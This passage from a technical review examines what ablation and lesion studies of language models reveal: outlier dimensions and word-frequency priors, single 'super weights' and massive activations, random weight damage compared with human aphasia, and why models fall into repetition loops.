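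Stable-12b differs in another way. Deleting its outlier dimensions lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, but the model then predicts fewer different tokens and predicts common ones more often. On their own, these dimensions typically give the correct token a probability of about one in a trillion, far worse than a uniform guess. Macocco and colleagues do not explain what role the dimensions play.

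### The opposite result in BERT

An earlier knockout of outliers had the opposite effect. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) found that disabling a tiny number of unusually large parameters severely damages BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) replicated this by disabling two dimensions in every layer of BERT-base, which set just 48 individual parameters out of 110 million to zero. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while disabling two random dimensions had no effect. When the researchers hid words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, the damaged model predicted common tokens more often and rare ones less often than the intact model did.

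Macocco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to two differences. They studied models that predict the next token only from earlier text, and they defined outliers by the values a dimension takes in the last layer. Puccetti and colleagues instead looked for large parameters that recur in the same dimension across layers, and they required that disabling the dimension greatly reduce accuracy.

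The second difference may be enough to explain the results. Puccetti and colleagues' knockout affects every layer, so it can prevent BERT from gathering information about the sentence. They found that it removed a prominent attention pattern, in which most tokens attend to punctuation and to special tokens that mark where sentences end. A model that has lost much of its context but still has a frequency prior would predict more common words. Deleting last-layer dimensions that carry the prior, while leaving the context intact, would make the model predict fewer. Neither group tested this account directly, but it fits both results. If it is right, an increase in common words shows which information remained after a knockout, not what the deleted part did.

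Word frequency seems to affect how BERT's outliers develop. Puccetti and colleagues trained a smaller BERT on text in which they replaced many common tokens with rare ones. Disabling this model's worst outlier lowered its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 12.7 and 31.8 for two models trained on text that kept its common tokens. The altered text also made the model worse overall, which may account for some of the difference.

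### Other places where models store word frequency

Some models keep part of their frequency prior in an actual bias. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the bias vector that BERT and GPT-2 add just after the final rescaling. It adds a fixed amount to each token's logit. The researchers removed it and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's average prediction and the unigram distribution:

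| Model | Intact | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Without the bias, the average prediction became flatter, with more probability on rare words. GPT-2 small then wrote text full of proper nouns, repetition and broken grammar, and its perplexity rose from 19.4 to 65.9. GPT-2 xl's perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 12.1. Real models therefore differ in how much of the base rate they store in a bias, like the models in the first section's example. Large GPT-2 models must get most of their frequency information from somewhere else. Many newer models, including llama-8b and mistral-7b, must do so too, because their final rescaling step has no bias.

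The bias also changes with further training. After Kobayashi and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the bias's effect on each token and the token's frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. This is good evidence that the bias tracks token frequencies in the training data.

Single neurons can adjust the prior from one input to the next. A neuron is one entry in the internal vector of a feed-forward layer, and it adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) mean-ablated each last-layer neuron and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while preventing the logits from moving towards or away from the log frequencies of the tokens. They called a neuron a token-frequency neuron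 if this constraint removed much of its effect on the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues found several such neurons in Pythia 410M, a smaller relative of pythia-12b. When active, one of them, neuron 23.417, moves the model's predictions closer to the unigram distribution by *suppressing* common tokens. They conclude that the rest of the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants, and that this neuron corrects the excess. Removing it would therefore tend to make the model overproduce common words relative to their base rate. A researcher who saw only that output might think the knockout had exposed the base-rate prior, when it had removed a correction to that prior.

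Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measure how strongly a model relies on word frequency at each token. They look for a vector d that comes as close as possible to producing the unigram distribution when the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. They then split the model's last vector into λd and a remainder at right angles to d, which gives

P(token | context) ∝ P_unigram(token)^λ × L(token)

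where L comes from the remainder. If λ is 1, word frequency has its full weight, and if λ is 0, d contributes nothing. Finding a single best vector isn't surprising in itself, because the fitting method always returns one. But in trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models the vector reproduces the unigram distribution well, while in untrained models it does little better than a uniform distribution. The split is less clean than the formula suggests, since the remainder can also favour common tokens.

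In ordinary text, λ starts high and falls as a passage continues. Shuffling the tokens keeps it high, and splicing in an unrelated passage makes it jump back up at the splice. Stolfo and colleagues had similarly found that Pythia 410M's predictions are closer to the unigram distribution when the model is less certain. These results show that undamaged models rely more on word frequency when ordinary inputs are less informative, which a knockout alone can't show. They are also compatible with Macocco and colleagues' finding that the outlier dimensions are nearly constant, since λ depends on the whole vector and the other dimensions can offset the outliers.

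Liu and colleagues also changed λ directly. Reducing it by 35 percent in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 87.7 to about 89.5 percent, while increasing it or making equally large changes in a random direction lowered accuracy. In one problem, the intact model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the host out when it divided the cookies. With λ reduced, the model wrote the less common word "invited" instead of the comma, and it counted the host. The benefit may not be general, because although the best setting improved accuracy in all nine models, the improvement was statistically significant in only two. Choosing the best of many settings also makes some improvement likely by chance.

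### Frequency comes first in training

A frequency prior is one of the first things a language model learns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 snapshots taken during the training of transformers and two other types of network. The researchers used three measures to predict the log probability that each snapshot gave a word: the word's frequency, how often it followed the preceding four words in the training data, and how similar its meaning was to the context. The weight on frequency was the first to rise sharply. At its peak, the three measures together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variance.

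The weight on frequency then fell as the weight on the preceding words rose, and it fell further in larger models. But even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the preceding four words justified. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern in which models learn to predict individual tokens early if they are frequent and much later if they are rare.

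The outlier dimensions appear after this first phase. Macocco and colleagues tested earlier versions of pythia-12b and found that at training step 500 it predicted only 667 different tokens and greatly overused words such as "the", "that" and "and". It had just one outlier dimension, and deleting it did not affect accuracy. By step 4,000 there were 38, but deleting them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The drop grew to 3.3 points at step 16,000 and 8.7 in the finished model. The model already had a frequency prior at step 500, but the knockout did not reveal it because the prior came from other parts of the model at that stage.

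## One deleted weight and a flood of stopwords

The effects of a knockout near the start of a model pass through nearly every layer before they reach the output. The most extreme known example comes from *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, in which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly 7 billion weights in Meta's Llama-7B to zero. The model then wrote gibberish, and its probabilities shifted from meaningful words towards stopwords. Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight and conclude that it suppresses stopwords. If so, the knockout may have released a frequency prior that the model already had.

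### How one weight reaches the output

Each feed-forward layer in Llama-7B expands the residual stream at a token into a longer vector h, then multiplies h by a matrix W to return to the original length. Number j in the result is

y_j = Σ W_jk × h_k

This sum normally has thousands of small terms. But in the third layer, h_7003 is very large at the first token of a text, and the weight that connects it to output 3968 is also unusually large. Their product dominates the sum, producing what Yu and colleagues call a super activation. Because later layers only add to the residual stream (through skip connections), the super activation stays in dimension 3968 at the same size through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. Setting the weight to zero shrinks the super activation by 75 percent.

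A single prompt is enough to find a super weight. The researchers look for a layer where both h and y contain a spike, and the positions of the two spikes give the weight's row and column. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and the most they found in any model was six.

They compared the knockout with removing the 7,000 largest other weights in Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight:

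| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) | Perplexity on C4 (web text) | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.11 | 7.08 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other weights removed | 69.22 | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.14 | 763.65 | 1,211.11 |
| Super weight removed, super activation restored | 50.09 | 476.23 | 720.57 |

The last row shows a test of whether losing the super activation explains the damage. Restoring it recovered about 43 percent of the lost accuracy, but that figure is probably too high. The restored model's scores match the intact model's to two decimal places on two of the seven tests but remain far lower on the other five, which looks like a copying error. The recovery is about 31 percent without those two tests, and only about 10 percent when measured by loss on WikiText-2, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Most of the damage must therefore come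 from something other than the loss of the super activation. The super weight also affects dimension 3968 at all the other tokens, and the restoration did not undo that.

Yu and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage. Without the super weight, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold, and that of a comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent. The models Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B also shifted towards stopwords.

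### A replication that depends on how researchers find the weight

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the knockout on ten models, and five collapsed. Random guessing on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Weights removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy (%) |
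|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

The other five were Gemma-2-9B-it, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. Their perplexity and accuracy hardly changed, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect is not universal.

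But the researchers chose the weights differently for the two groups of models. For the models that collapsed, they credit the locations to Yu and colleagues, who search for spikes (although the published list has no entry for Llama-3-8B). For the other five, they removed the two largest weights they could find. Size is a poor guide, as the experiment with 7,000 large weights already showed. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B are bigger than those in OLMo-1B, yet removing them does nothing. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are also close relatives, so it would be surprising if only one had super weights. The five unaffected models may well have super weights that this method missed.

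In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes on each of 1,000 passages, so the search doesn't require a specially chosen prompt.

### Constants that attract attention

A super activation is a massive activation, a term from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while a typical value in the same layer is 0.2. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, whereas the outlier dimensions that favour frequent words are large at the position where the model makes its prediction. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They occur in two dimensions, and the model's super weight writes to one of them, 2533.

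When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity on WikiText became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0 to 36.8 percent. Zeroing the same number of typical activations had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts also had no effect, leaving perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.9 percent.

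Mean ablation did no harm, so massive activations must carry almost no information about the text. In Li and Janson's terms, zeroing them involves very little deletion, and nearly all the harm comes from giving the later layers a value that never occurred in training.

Later layers depend on this constant because an attention head must divide its attention among the current and earlier tokens in shares that add up to 1, even if none of those tokens is useful. Once massive activations appear, heads direct most of their attention to the tokens that contain them, which researchers call attention sinks. Sun and colleagues found that heads retrieve nearly the same vector from a sink at every position, so the sink acts as a constant bias. When they trained a small GPT-2 with explicit bias vectors in its heads, it performed just as well and developed no massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse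 and the Sink* (2026) describes sinks as a learned way of switching off heads that the model doesn't need. The sinks disappeared when the model had an explicit gate for that purpose.

Removing the sinks would force idle heads to attend to ordinary tokens and add irrelevant vectors to the residual stream. Some models can lose their sinks this way. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B formed no sinks after researchers removed what the first feed-forward layer adds at the first token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studies models that split each feed-forward layer into many subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Removing 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B made its output repetitive and uninformative. Removing the experts that create massive activations in these models also made the sinks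 collapse.

Yu and colleagues expected the same in their models, but the sinks survived the loss of the super weights. A possible reason is that a quarter of the super activation remained in Llama-7B, which may be enough to keep attracting attention. Whatever the reason, a collapse of the sinks can't explain the stopwords in these models.

### The unigram test

If the damaged model has fallen back on word frequencies, its perplexity should be close to that of a unigram model, which predicts the unigram distribution at every position. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) notes that the lowest loss such a model can achieve is the entropy of those frequencies, so

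unigram perplexity = exp(−Σ p_t log p_t)

where p_t is the frequency of token t. This is also a ceiling for a partial-information prior. Additional information never increases the lowest achievable loss, so a good guess based on fragments of the context should do at least as well as one based on frequencies alone. A damaged model that scores much worse than a unigram model isn't making a good guess from either.

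The other benchmark is uniform guessing, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives as the baseline that any useful model must beat. Its perplexity equals the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama, according to *OWL* (2023). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) says the first OLMo models used a slightly extended version of the vocabulary from GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier open model. The original vocabulary has 50,257 entries, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022).

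Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, estimated the loss of the best unigram model on WikiText-103 for several vocabularies. It was 1.84 per character for TinyLlama, which uses Llama's vocabulary, and 1.64 for GPT-NeoX-20B. Multiplying by the average number of characters per token and exponentiating gives the perplexity per token. At four characters per token, a common rule of thumb for English, the results are about 1,600 for Llama and 700 for OLMo. The ranges in this table allow for 3.5 to 4.5 characters:

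| WikiText perplexity | Llama-7B | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5.67 | 13.09 |
| Best unigram model (estimate) | 600 to 3,900 | 300 to 1,600 |
| Without super weights | 1,211 | 47,951 |
| Uniform guess | 32,000 | about 50,300 |

Llama-7B passes the test and OLMo-1B fails it badly. For scale, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists the perplexity of Pythia-160m, a small model that shares GPT-NeoX-20B's vocabulary, as 51,211 after 8 training steps and 1,686 after 256. By this measure, the damaged OLMo-1B is about as good as a model that has barely started training.

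The OLMo figures in this comparison may be per word rather than per token. *Megatron-LM* (2019) divides the total loss on WikiText by the number of original words instead of the number of tokens, which gives a higher perplexity. Yu and colleagues report 10.12 for the intact OLMo-1B, while Subramanian and colleagues report 13.09. If the units account for the whole difference, there are 1.11 tokens per word (ln 13.09 / ln 10.12), and 47,951 per word becomes about 16,000 per token, which is still ten times the top of the unigram range. OLMo's frequencies also come from its own training data rather than from Wikipedia, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

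A model can favour stopwords and still have a very high perplexity. Suppose half of the correct tokens are common ones, and the damaged model gives each of them a probability of 5 percent. For the overall perplexity to reach 16,000, the model must typically give the other correct tokens a probability of about 1 in 13 million. A unigram model would give most content words a far higher probability.

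OLMo-7B is an even clearer case because it still answers 60.5 percent of ARC-Easy questions correctly, although its perplexity is nearly as bad as OLMo-1B's. A model that predicted from word frequencies alone would ignore the question and presumably score much closer to 25 percent. The damaged OLMo-7B still uses the question, yet it predicts text worse than word frequencies would. A unigram prior gives every token that occurs in the data a positive probability, so it can't produce the infinite perplexities of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B either. The fallback output of these models is mainly an artifact.

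Llama-7B's result is compatible with a frequency prior but doesn't establish one. Many distributions have a perplexity of 1,211, including one that spreads its probability evenly over 1,211 tokens and always includes the correct one. The increase in stopwords is also inconclusive. On ordinary text, the average probability a calibrated model gives commas already matches their frequency. Falling back on the base rate would make the prediction the same at every position without changing this average, so a tenfold increase would be a large overshoot. In LAMBADA, however, the last word of a passage is rarely a stopword and never a comma, so the intact model should give commas very little probability there. A return to their ordinary frequency could easily be a tenfold increase.

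Measuring the damaged model's average prediction on ordinary text and comparing it with the unigram distribution, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for GPT-2, would resolve this. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that if a model uses only simple statistics of its data, deleting the more complex ones shouldn't harm its performance. This suggests a second test. If the damaged Llama-7B uses only word frequencies, it should predict text about as well when the tokens are in random order.

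### Whether the weight suppresses stopwords

Apple, where most of the team worked, describes the super activation as biasing the model away from stopwords, an effect that disappears when the super weight is removed. This is a claim of release, like Jackson's account of brain damage. It is hard to check in normal use because the super activation has the same size on every prompt, so the suppressing signal is never weak in ordinary text.

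A constant could still suppress stopwords to correct a tendency elsewhere in the model to overpredict them, but that alone would not explain why removing the super weight cut Llama-7B's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 75.3 to 39.6 percent. If the weight did nothing else, removing it would raise the probability of stopwords and reduce that of every other word by the same factor. The model would still prefer "cold" to "purple" after "Winter is". Multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the listed answers, so accuracy should change little. Instead, the model largely lost the ability to tell which answer fits the question.

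The location of the super activation is also evidence against a direct effect. It usually occurs at the first token, while the logits for the next word are computed from the residual stream at the last token. The super activation can therefore influence those logits only through attention heads in the layers between. Macocco and colleagues, by contrast, could calculate how much each outlier dimension added to a token's logit. Yu and colleagues don't report a comparable calculation.

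Losing the super weight more likely disrupts the model's use of context, which makes stopwords more probable. Puccetti and colleagues saw the same increase in common words when they disabled two dimensions throughout BERT. We can't infer the weight's function from the stopwords, just as we can't infer the missing part's function from the howl of Gregory's radio.

Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weights by factors of up to 3. At the best setting, Llama-7B's average accuracy rose from 70.1 to 70.5 percent, and three other models gained 0.1 points or less. These small gains may be chance, since they chose the best factor using the same tests. They didn't report what happened to stopwords. If the super weights suppress stopwords, modestly increasing the size of those weights should make stopwords less likely and leave the order of the other words mostly unchanged.

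## Loops and stock phrases after random damage

Yu and colleagues removed a single, carefully chosen weight. Brain damage is rarely so selective, so researchers who compare networks with patients often damage many connections at once. Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice established this approach in 1991 with an attractor network, which settles into one of the stable states it has learned. After damage, the network made errors like those of people with deep dyslexia, who may misread a word as another with a related meaning.

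Large language models often repeat themselves or fall back on stock phrases after similar damage. Undamaged models also get stuck in loops, so a loop after damage is weaker evidence than it seems that the damage has exposed a prior.

### Zeroing weights at random

In the largest study of this kind, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models with about 1 billion parameters each: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3. A base model has only learned to predict text, while instruction tuning trains it further to respond to requests.

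Each knockout affected one weight matrix in one layer. Four of the seven matrices belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the residual stream. The other three, called gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward layer. The damaged version of a matrix W is

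W′ = W ⊙ M, where each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so s is the expected fraction of weights set to zero. The researchers used severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

The models responded to 20 prompts, such as a request to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and generated at most 80 tokens per response. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. The symptoms come from the Text Aphasia Battery, a text-only adaptation of a clinical test, and include unclear meaning, invented words, stock phrases and repetition. Scores for individual symptoms are not very reliable. When a Qwen model rescored 500 outputs, it agreed with Gemini hardly more often than chance. Roll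 and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the overall pattern of symptoms.

### Attention damage and feed-forward damage

Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4 percent of outputs, and attention damage in 56.8 percent. Outputs were more often vague, formulaic or off topic after feed-forward damage. The overall difference between the two symptom patterns was about as large as the effect of raising the severity by one step. This difference is an average tendency, and a classifier given the symptoms from a single knockout identified the kind of damage only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

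Intact Gemma described the pushing scene as "a moment of conflict and potential tension". Without the key matrix in layer 12, it mostly repeated "The boy is pushing the girl." Without the gate matrix in the first layer, it wrote "the" over and over, with a full stop after each one. Roll and colleagues noticed that gate damage often reduced outputs to punctuation or repeated function words.

At full severity, however, this effect can't be specific to the gate matrix. The feed-forward layers in these models compute

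f(x) = W_down [g(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)]

where g is a nonlinear function with g(0) = 0. Setting any of the three matrices to zero makes f(x) zero. Much the same is true of attention, so the seven complete knockouts amount to only three:

| Matrix set to zero | Effect on the layer |
|---|---|
| Query or key | Heads spread their attention evenly over the tokens they can see |
| Value or output | Heads add nothing |
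| Gate, up or down | The feed-forward layer adds nothing |

One of the paper's controls supports this, since removing either the gate or the up matrices from the first 13 layers of Gemma gave identical scores. The equivalence may also help explain why query damage had similar effects to key damage across the whole study, and value damage had similar effects to output damage.

Gemma therefore repeats "the" when its first feed-forward layer adds nothing. The repetition looks like a base-rate prior, but it could also result from losing the attention sinks, which LLaMA3-8B lost after a similar knockout. Removing the query or key matrix has a different drawback because the heads still write an average over all the visible tokens to the residual stream, which is closer to spoofing than to deletion.

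A test on transcripts of human speech gives more direct evidence of a shift towards common words. Roll and colleagues measured the average log probability that Gemma gave each token in responses from people without aphasia. It was −11.27 for the intact model and −8.54 after they removed the gate matrix in layer 10, which correspond to perplexities of about 78,000 and 5,100. They suggest that the damaged model concentrates its probability on common tokens such as articles. That is plausible, but the intact model scored so poorly that the damage could have raised the score merely by weakening its bias towards its own style of reply, which is strong in instruction-tuned models.

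### Depth, size and training

Damage to early layers did the most harm. It most often caused unclear meaning, invented words and missing function words, while false starts and garbled words peaked with damage around 60 percent of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect. The later peaks are less certain because the symptoms are rare. Garbled words and similar errors appeared in only about 0.2 percent of outputs.

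Larger models were harder to disrupt. Damaging a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced no detectable symptoms. Removing a quarter of the gate weights in several layers at once caused loops in 41 percent of outputs, compared with 2 percent for the key weights.

Instruction-tuned models had 81 percent fewer symptoms than base models, although the relative frequencies of the symptoms were similar. Base models may have more symptoms even when intact, because they are less likely to stop after answering, and greedy decoding can then send them into a loop. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that instruction tuning protects a model from damage.

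### Controls for the type of damage

Since zero is an arbitrary replacement, Roll and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Gemma with mean values. Using the average weight of the whole matrix gave results close to those for zeros. But this was almost the same knockout, because positive and negative weights nearly cancel out, and the replacement values together were only 0.2 percent as large as the weights they replaced. Using the average of each row or column gave text less similar to the zero results. None of these versions is mean ablation in the usual sense, which preserves the average *output* of a part, so the study doesn't show whether the loops would survive that.

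Removing the gate matrices from Gemma's first 13 layers cut its average response from 27 words to one, and judging by the figures, it gave the same string of punctuation for all 20 prompts. In a better control, removing the same number of weights at random left responses at least as long and varied as before, although one scoring method found symptoms slightly more often. The model's fallback output therefore depends on where the damage occurs, not just on how many weights are missing.

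The text a damaged model produces also depends on chance. At a severity of 0.75, the researchers compared simple features of the text, such as length and repetition, across several random masks. Texts from two masks on the same type of matrix differed almost as much as texts from key damage differed from texts from feed-forward damage. A learned fallback should be more consistent. If a model reverts to a particular response whenever it lacks some information, that response shouldn't depend much on which weights the researchers deleted to remove the information.

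### Whether the damage resembles human aphasia

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about the comparison with patients. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, they tried to reproduce two types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful, ungrammatical phrases but understand speech relatively well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

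Wang and colleagues finetuned two models on transcripts from patients with each type and identified the parts that contributed most to learning them, rather than choosing weights at random. In OLMoE, whose feed-forward layers each contain 64 experts, a part was one expert. In the related model OLMo, which has ordinary feed-forward layers, it was a single dimension inside a feed-forward layer. They then damaged up to 2 percent of the parts in the original models by silencing them or replacing their weights with random numbers.

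The Western Aphasia Battery is a clinical test scored out of 100, with anything below 93.8 classed as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82 on text versions of the test. Damaging the selected parts lowered the score more than damaging equal numbers of random parts. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE answered only "Yes" after Broca-targeted damage. OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after Wernicke-targeted damage, but it could still reply normally after random damage.

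The random control shows that the selected parts matter, but not that they matter specifically for aphasia. A part that contributes a lot to learning patients' speech may be important for language in general. Damaging parts that are equally important for learning ordinary speech would be a stronger control. The overall score also measures severity, so it can't show which type of aphasia a model resembles. The scores for the two types of damage soon became similar in OLMo but separated more clearly in OLMoE, which Wang and colleagues attribute to OLMoE's division into experts.

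Roll and colleagues compared the damaged models' symptoms with those in 6,000 transcripts from people with and without aphasia. The meaning was unclear in 45.2 percent of the human transcripts and 14.4 percent of the models' outputs. Word-finding difficulty was also more common in the human transcripts (22.2 percent, compared with 0.3 percent), but repetition was more common in the models' outputs (43.4 percent, compared with 10.9 percent). In a smaller set that human experts had scored, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 model texts did. There were still some similarities. For example, the symptoms after key damage resembled those of anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words.

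The studies don't contradict each other directly, since Roll and colleagues never tested the parts that Wang and colleagues selected. Targeted damage may move a model's output towards a human syndrome even if most damage does not. But overall symptoms differ so much that a curt or repetitive answer is poor evidence of a human-like deficit. For loops, undamaged models are a closer comparison than patients.

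### Loops without damage

On prompts that asked for a description or a story, Roll and colleagues averaged the rates of repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic. The average was 33.4 percent for damaged models and 32.3 percent for intact ones. Damage therefore added very little on average, though it probably matters more for some models than others. Intact Gemma, for instance, produced no loops in the 20-prompt control.

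Undamaged language models also repeat themselves. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) found that 43 percent of the short word sequences in an intact model's greedy output were repeats, compared with 0.5 percent in human text. The model also overused common words.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues argue in *From Loops to Oops* (2024) that repetition is one of several ways intact models respond to a lack of knowledge. They gave models from the Pythia, Llama and OLMo families lists to complete, such as a list of 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The models usually began with correct answers, then invented some, and finally repeated earlier ones. In longer passages, the models often went through an intermediate stage of rephrasing what they had already written.

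The same order appeared when Ivgi and colleagues compared models. Smaller models and those with less training mostly repeated themselves, while larger, longer-trained and instruction-tuned models invented more answers. Even when the researchers didn't specify the number of answers, the average number of repetitions per list fell from 16.4 in the smallest Pythia model to 9.7 in the largest, while invented answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, also replaced repetitions with invented answers.

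Part of the order within a list follows from how repetitions are counted. An answer counts as a repetition only if it appeared earlier, so repetitions can't come first, and they become more likely as the list grows. The statistical test didn't account for this, because it compared the lists with randomly ordered ones. The differences between models don't have this problem, and they suggest that a knockout could cause loops simply by making a capable model behave like a weaker or less certain one.

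Loops also occur when a model has almost nothing to respond to. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models openings such as "Actually," or a single punctuation mark, without the usual chat formatting. They collected 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They classed a text as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least 10 characters five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5 percent of the text. Overall, 6.8 percent of the texts were degenerate, with rates from 1.9 percent for DeepSeek models to 10.3 percent for Qwen models. The loops usually began after thousands of characters of coherent text, and more than 96 percent of them continued to the length limit.

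The repeated text also varied by model family. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, 34 percent of the repeated phrases were empty code blocks. Polite expressions such as "let me know" appeared in 27.8 percent of Qwen's degenerate texts but only 0.6 percent of DeepSeek's, and some of Llama's loops contained links to social media accounts. These phrases almost certainly reflect what the models saw in training. But they aren't a base-rate prior, because a model can write thousands of characters about many subjects before it starts repeating a phrase.

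### How repetition reinforces itself

A loop is hard to escape because each repetition makes the next one more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this by giving a model the same sentence repeatedly. For example, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens, and further copies raised the probabilities until they levelled off. Even strings of random tokens showed the effect, though it was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports the same effect in language models of various sizes and finds that even one repeated token can trigger it.

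Greedy decoding makes the first repetition more likely. Suppose that at each step in a ten-token sentence, the token that copies the previous sentence has a probability of 40 percent and no other token has more than 30 percent. A greedy decoder always copies the whole sentence, while sampling copies it only about once in 10,000 attempts (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). If repetition then raises the probability to 99 percent per token, sampling also copies the next sentence about 90 percent of the time. Loops can therefore persist in Kwon and Zou's experiment, even though it didn't use greedy decoding.

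Copying is generally useful because names and technical terms recur in ordinary text, but whole sentences rarely do. Xu and colleagues found that only 0.02 percent of sentences in WikiText-103 repeat the one before. Loops are therefore a poor guide to how often sentences repeat in the training data, even if the tendency to copy comes from training.

Even very rare examples may teach a model to continue a loop once it has begun. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trained small transformers to find paths through a simple network of points. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the models behaved almost normally at first. But once they had gone round a loop several times, the probability of going round again approached 1. That prediction is reasonable given the training data, because long loops occurred only in the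 endless examples.

### When a loop begins with a reasonable guess

Pipis and colleagues also show how missing information can start a loop. Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with a different correct next step. In every situation, the training data take the correct step with probability 1 − p and go back to the start with probability p. A model that can't tell the situations apart does best by predicting the average over all of them:

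P(go back) = p
P(each possible next step) = (1 − p) / n

This is a partial-information prior, and it follows from the same reasoning as Kang and colleagues' optimal constant solution. If p is 0.3 and there are five situations, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each next step has 0.14. These probabilities are a good guess, but a greedy decoder always picks the most likely option, so it loops, going back every time when the training data do so only 30 percent of the time.

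A transformer that Pipis and colleagues trained on such a task behaved much as this predicts. With greedy decoding, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of cases, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20 percent. It hardly looped on an easier version where it could learn the correct step. Real models showed a similar pattern. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30 percent of its attempts at competition mathematics problems, compared with 4 percent for its larger teacher model, and it looped more on harder problems.

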